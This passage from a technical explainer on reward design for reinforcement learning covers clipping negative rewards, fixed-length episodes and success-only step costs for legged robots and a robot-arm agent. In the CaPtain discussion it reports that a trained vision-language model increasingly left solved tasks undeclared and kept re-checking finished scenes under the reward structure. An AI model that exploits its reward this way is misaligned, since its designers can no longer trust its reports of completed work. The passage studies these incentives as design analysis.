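Another way to avoid negative step rewards is to replace them with zeros. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, part of the documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, a software library that trains legged robots, includes code that adds up all the rewards and penalties at each step. If the total is negative, an optional setting changes it to zero. This setting is on by default in the library's *legged robot config*.

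Suppose that in one step a robot earns 0.6 points for following its instructions and loses 1.5 for moving jerkily. If negative totals are raised to zero, the robot gets 0 for that step instead of −0.9. Falling ends the episode and also gives zero from then on, so the robot can't improve its score by falling.

But clipping also turns a step total of −6 into zero, so the robot receives no further penalty for making a bad step much worse. Clipping can also make erratic behavior score higher than steady behavior. A robot that alternates between +2 and −2 averages zero without clipping and 1 with it, while a robot that earns 0.5 at every step averages 0.5 either way.

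Clipping can also erase the catastrophe penalty. On the dock, it sets the reward for every ordinary step to zero, along with the −21 for the step over the edge. Only the last step of a delivery keeps its reward, which is 9. With γ = 0.99, the safe 60-step route is worth about 5.0 at the start, and the 20-step shortcut, with its 5% risk of a fall, is worth about 7.1, so the robot takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty makes no difference if the program adds it before clipping. If the program adds it after clipping, a penalty above about 51 makes the safe route better.

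The exponential rewards that Hämäläinen and colleagues used for the pendulum are only slightly higher for bad steps than for very bad ones. Costs of 4 and 9 become rewards of about 0.018 and 0.0001, so an agent has little incentive to choose the smaller of two large mistakes.

Once steps have positive rewards, a designer can use an early ending as a punishment, as in *DeepMimic*. LeggedGym-Ex implements *Constraints as Terminations*, a method for legged robots whose name describes this idea. If a robot would earn an average of 200 more points by continuing, a 5% chance of termination lowers its expected total by 10 points.

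### Keeping every episode the same length

An agent can't shorten an episode that always runs for a fixed number of steps, but it may still be able to avoid the costs within it. Hämäläinen and colleagues point out that a simulated humanoid easily learns to rest on the ground if the cost of effort is too high.

To prevent this, a failed agent has to go on losing at least as much per step as it would by waiting safely. Suppose every episode on the dock lasts 200 steps. A robot that falls stays at the bottom and keeps losing 1 point per step, while a robot that delivers its box loses nothing more. The returns are:

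- delivering: −50
- standing still: −200
- falling: −200 − P

Any penalty above zero now makes falling the worst of the three. This is also true with discounting, because the fallen robot and the stationary one lose the same points at the same times. The designer doesn't have to know how far away the goal is or what the best safe policy would score.

The costs must stop after a delivery. If the robot kept losing a point per step regardless of the outcome, every policy would lose 200 points, and the step cost would no longer favor the direct route. The program therefore still has to distinguish success from failure, which the single learned absorbing state of Kostrikov and colleagues couldn't do.

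The other drawback is the time spent simulating a robot that has already failed, which is one of the reasons designers end episodes early. A program can avoid this by adding up the remaining step costs and subtracting the total from the reward when the robot fails. For a fall after 2 steps on the dock, the total is 198 points without discounting, or about 85 with γ = 0.99. This is the same penalty for the rest of the episode as before, except that it can account for discounting.

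### Charging only after success

A designer can also restrict the step cost to the part of the episode where stopping is the right thing to do. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaPtain*, used such a cost to train a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to control a robot arm. The model handles up to 60 requests per episode and usually answers each with code that moves the arm or examines the scene. When it has finished the task, it should declare this by calling a function. Its reward at the end of an episode is:

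- 1 for solving the task and declaring it finished
- 0.25 for solving the task without declaring it finished
- 0 for an ordinary failure
- −0.1 for running out of time, requests or actions
- −0.3 for declaring an unsolved task finished

Once the simulator first judges the task solved, the model also loses 0.008 points for each physical action and 0.005 for each request, up to a total of 0.45. This penalty doesn't apply before then, so it gives the model no reason to abandon an unsolved task. It does encourage the model to declare a solved task finished, which is what the designers want. Even after the maximum penalty, a model that solves the task and declares it finished keeps 0.55 of its 1 point, more than it would get for any failure.

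Fan and colleagues added the cost after an earlier training run in which the model failed to declare a growing share of solved tasks finished, reaching about 20% per round. The model kept measuring and checking scenes that were already correct, even though there was no survival bonus.

The new penalty only partly solved the problem. On 240 test episodes, reinforcement learning raised the number of tasks the agent solved from 133 to 177, but the number it solved without declaring them finished also rose, from 8 to 15. In separate tests later in training, the agent still solved about 65% of tasks, but the share it both solved and declared finished fell from about 60% to 44%. Fan and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version as their final model.

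The paper gives several reasons for the decline. A model that never declares success still earns 0.25, and the penalty for continuing is small and capped. The network that estimates the chance of success also gives every solved scene a value close to 1, so its estimates provide no credit for stopping.

A much higher cost could discourage the model from solving the task at all. If it solves the task, loses the full 0.45 and never declares success, its total is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, which is lower than the reward for running out of time. Training episodes normally end well before the model loses that much, because the program stops an episode once the task has stayed solved for 15 requests in a row. Those requests lower its total by 0.075, and the model would need another 22 physical actions to bring the total below zero.

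Some of the other costs in *CaPtain* do apply to unsolved tasks, and these can favor quitting. The model loses 0.02 for each failed or rejected action, and 0.008 for each action beyond one and a half times the typical number. It can also end the episode by replying without any code, which on an unsolved task appears to count as an ordinary failure, worth 0. If p is the chance of success and the alternative is running out of requests, carrying on is worth

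p − 0.1 × (1 − p),

so quitting is better when p is below about 9%. If the model also expects ten rejected actions along the way, quitting is better below about 27%. The late-training failures that Fan and colleagues describe went the other way, with the model continuing for too long.

### Conditions and side effects

| Remedy | Condition under which it works | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a failed episode for its unused budget or time | The program recognizes success, and discounting doesn't wipe out the charge | An agent that is bound to fail has no reason to economize |
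| Charge an estimate of the remaining cost | The estimate is high enough, even after discounting | A low estimate rewards stopping short; a very high one destabilizes training |
| Survival bonus | In a task with a goal, the bonus is slightly below the step cost | The agent stalls if the bonus is too large |
| Reward for progress | The measure of progress follows a usable route | Waiting and detours still lose points |
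| Clip negative totals at zero | The program adds any catastrophe penalty after clipping | Bad and very bad steps score the same |
| Fixed length, with costs continuing after failure | Failure costs at least as much per step as waiting safely | The program spends time simulating failed agents |
| Step cost only after success | The program can detect success during training | The agent keeps checking its work if the cost is too small |
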